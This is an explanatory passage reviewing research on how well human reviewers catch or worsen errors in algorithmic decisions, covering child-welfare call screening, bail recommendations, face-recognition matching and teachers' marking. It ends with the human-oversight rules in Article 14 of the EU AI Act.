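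The workers had information that the faulty score lacked, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well. The tool didn't show its inputs or explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged workers from opening the records.

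The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong, because someone who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. They investigated 58% of the cases that deserved a mandatory mark before the launch and 71% afterwards, so they didn't ignore the score completely. The study doesn't show how often they overrode a correct score and made the decision worse.

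### Judges who override a working score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how reliable review is when bail judges do it, using cases from a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges receive a report that scores each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommends release or detention. By law, they may consider only these risks. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

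A judge may override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people, and such an override doesn't show how well she predicts their behaviour. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

Some of those defendants were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated it in three steps:

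1. The court rotates its judges, so the choice of judge for a given shift is close to random, and judges working at similar times see similar defendants.
2. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again.
3. They drew a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates how the whole group would have behaved, including those in jail.

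Many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

By this measure, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random (95% confidence interval about 41% to 97%).

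The comparison with random release is the less certain result. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, while the estimate from the line for all defendants is 14.7%. If both figures are right, the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail would have had a rate of only about 9%, which would mean judges were jailing the safer people. But the margin of error on the 14.7% is about two points, so the rate for jailed defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

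The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. In another version of the analysis, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. If judges had not been assigned almost at random, the same data would have been compatible with any share of judges doing worse, from 0% to 98%.

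### What the better judges do differently

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The only background factor that clearly mattered was police work, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group. Experience, a law degree, politics, sex and race don't explain the better judges' success, and neither does overriding the algorithm less often.

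Both groups of judges used the facts available to the algorithm in nearly the same way. They differed in how they used other facts, which might include one of Meehl's broken legs. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much.

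Judges also released fewer people after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. In the four shifts after a judge's first such case, release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. Less skilled judges reacted more strongly, and jailing more people did not detectably lower the rate of misconduct among those they released.

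These judges had less independent information than Allegheny's call workers. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and bail judges rarely get useful feedback. The two studies also addressed different questions, because De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at a broken score and Angelova and colleagues looked at one that worked. The same reviewer could do harm for years by overriding a working model and still prevent serious mistakes in the month it breaks.

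An agency could ask reviewers who override a score to name a relevant fact that the score doesn't account for, and relax that rule if monitoring shows that the model's inputs have changed. Neither study tested such a rule.

### Overrides that widen the gap between groups

Reviewers can also override a model more often for one group of people than for another, so that groups with the same scores get different decisions. Suppose an algorithm recommends release for 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants with identical scores. If judges override 20% of the recommendations for Black defendants and 10% of those for white defendants, they release 800 Black defendants and 900 white defendants.

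Judges in Kentucky received bail recommendations in some cases but not others. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this difference to study how the recommendations affected their decisions. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame for it.

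Lenient recommendations also widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two reasons given in an earlier version of this research. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and individual judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

Overrides have not had this effect elsewhere. In Allegheny County, call workers investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children after the county introduced the tool, and slightly more about white children. Angelova and colleagues estimate that, among defendants with the same underlying risk, about a third of the judges they studied produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm would have. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so reducing these gaps would not necessarily make decisions less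 accurate.

To find out which pattern it has, an agency needs to compare override rates for people in different groups who have the same score, counting harsh and lenient overrides separately, and then check outcomes where it can. It can't identify the pattern from overall accuracy.

### Picking a face from a list of look-alikes

Police forces and passport offices often use face recognition to search a large database. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, and a person decides whether any of them is a match. This is hard because a search through thousands or millions of photographs will find strangers who look very much like the person in the search photo.

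White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists from a system used to screen passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults, and on more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

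Telling reviewers that the software has found a match also affects their judgement. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely each pair of photographs was to show the same person. Some volunteers first saw a decision, "same" or "different", that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Seeing the decision moved their ratings by about one step on the scale, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person.

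The volunteers distinguished matching pairs from different ones as well as people who saw no decision. In signal detection theory, this means their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same while their criterion changed. They still looked at the faces, but after seeing "same" they needed less evidence to agree. This bias is dangerous when most of the candidates are strangers, because a lower criterion produces more false matches. An agency could reduce it by mixing the software's candidates with other faces and leaving out the scores and ranking, so that the reviewer can't tell which face the software rated the best match.

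### Selecting able reviewers

The examiners' results suggest that choosing the right people can greatly reduce errors. If passport officers are wrong on half the lists, examiners who are 20 points more accurate would be wrong on about 30%. The examiners still made many mistakes, and part of their advantage may come from training rather than natural ability.

People's natural ability to recognise faces varies widely. Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared their judgements of similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), the systems agreed most with the people who scored highest, and performed about as well as they did. An average person may therefore do worse than the software they are meant to check. Agreement sometimes differed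 between Black and white faces, and the difference depended on the system, so an agency should test its own software and reviewers on both.

Strong reviewers may correct fewer of the software's errors than their scores suggest if their judgements resemble the software's, because the same look-alikes may fool both. High agreement with the software doesn't prove that reviewers share its errors. A person and a system that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of yes-or-no cases, even if they never make the same mistake. An agency should therefore choose reviewers by how often they correct the software's known errors, as well as by their overall score.

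Finding the best judges takes much longer than giving a face test, which takes minutes because the examiner knows who is in each photograph. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and still found most estimates of individual judges' skill too imprecise to rely on. Skill did persist, however, with a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the first and second halves of their cases, after allowing for chance.

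Defendants released by the judges classed as more skilled had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm, while the rate for the other judges was 3.5 points higher. The researchers used the same outcomes to classify the judges, which probably exaggerates the difference. The results still suggest that a court could gain more from deciding who may override the algorithm than from setting a single rule for everyone. Job titles and years of service would be poor grounds for choosing either judges or passport officers.

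### Teachers and a mark of 5 out of 10

In Howard and colleagues' experiment, it made no difference whether a decision supposedly came from a computer or a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* that it sometimes does. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had marked it. Teachers could work out the fair mark from a list beside the exercise showing which of its five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

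Each teacher then gave a mark of their own. The table shows how far these marks were from the fair one, on average.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Distance if a colleague gave it | Distance if an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The difference was 0.3 points after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5). The supposed source made no significant difference for the lenient mark.

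The AI label had a small effect compared with the errors that teachers left uncorrected under either label. The suggested mark was three points from the fair one, and teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away, even though they could see the answers. The suggestion may not explain all of that remaining error, because some teachers may have disagreed that every answer deserved equal weight, and no group marked the exercise without a suggestion. Still, the result suggests that an agency should worry more about showing reviewers any suggested answer at all than about how the suggestion is labelled.

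Goulas and colleagues think teachers saw a harsh AI as competent. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers asked for teachers' opinions of the AI only after the teachers had given their marks, and teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both situations. The effect also appeared larger among younger teachers and those more confident with technology, though the differences between groups were imprecisely estimated. At the least, confidence with technology doesn't necessarily make someone a good reviewer.

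The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers generally let harsh errors stand. Teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague only when the suggested mark was too harsh, which hurts the student. Allegheny's call workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high, which can hurt families. But whether the suggested mark was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague, teachers' own marks ended up further from the fair one when the suggestion was too lenient. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained mistakes. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept recommendations that were too light and discount those that were too severe. An agency should measure correction rates separately for each direction of error, since the two kinds harm different people.

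### Can a rule make review work?

Many laws require a person to oversee the algorithm. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies may then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt the system on the grounds that a reviewer will catch its mistakes, then blame the reviewer when it hurts someone.

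Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use risk scores in online experiments, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Participants couldn't judge how accurate the scores were, and didn't adjust their reliance on the scores to how well they performed. The participants were not professionals, so the results are limited evidence about judges or call workers.

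The Allegheny study is a good reply to the claim that people can't review a model's scores well. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that software faults are always possible, and they want staff to have the power to override a score. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the most skilled judges improved on a working algorithm. Review also has purposes besides accuracy, since a person can listen to someone who objects, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. But this does little good if the reviewer lacks the time or authority to change the outcome.

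These replies show that review *can* work, but not that a law requiring it will make it work. Green, who also opposes automating everything, proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight is effective, then submit both to public review. Under that system, the Allegheny results would support human review, while the bail results would cast doubt on letting every judge override the score freely.

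### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight than most. Its rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, hiring and education. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with similar but less specific requirements.

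According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
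- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The article sets no minimum correction rate. It also requires only that people be *able* to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is weak protection, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law places too much of this duty on the companies that provide a system, and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The organisation using the system often decides how many cases a reviewer gets and how long she has for each. The analysis also says the awareness requirement is likely to be hard to enforce. A regulator would need to know what a reviewer should have decided to prove that she relied on the system too much, and nobody knows what the right decision was for a defendant who was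 jailed.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas can do serious harm.

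A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both will confirm only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if the same look-alikes fool them both. Howard and colleagues' results suggest that knowing about the software's match will push both reviewers in the same direction, even if neither sees the other's answer. Requiring both to confirm a match also rejects more true matches. If each independently confirms 90% of true matches, both will confirm only 81%.

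None of these requirements applies yet. The amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including remote identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to spell out how providers can meet their obligations. The standards could add requirements missing from Article 14, such as a test of how many known errors a system's reviewers correct.
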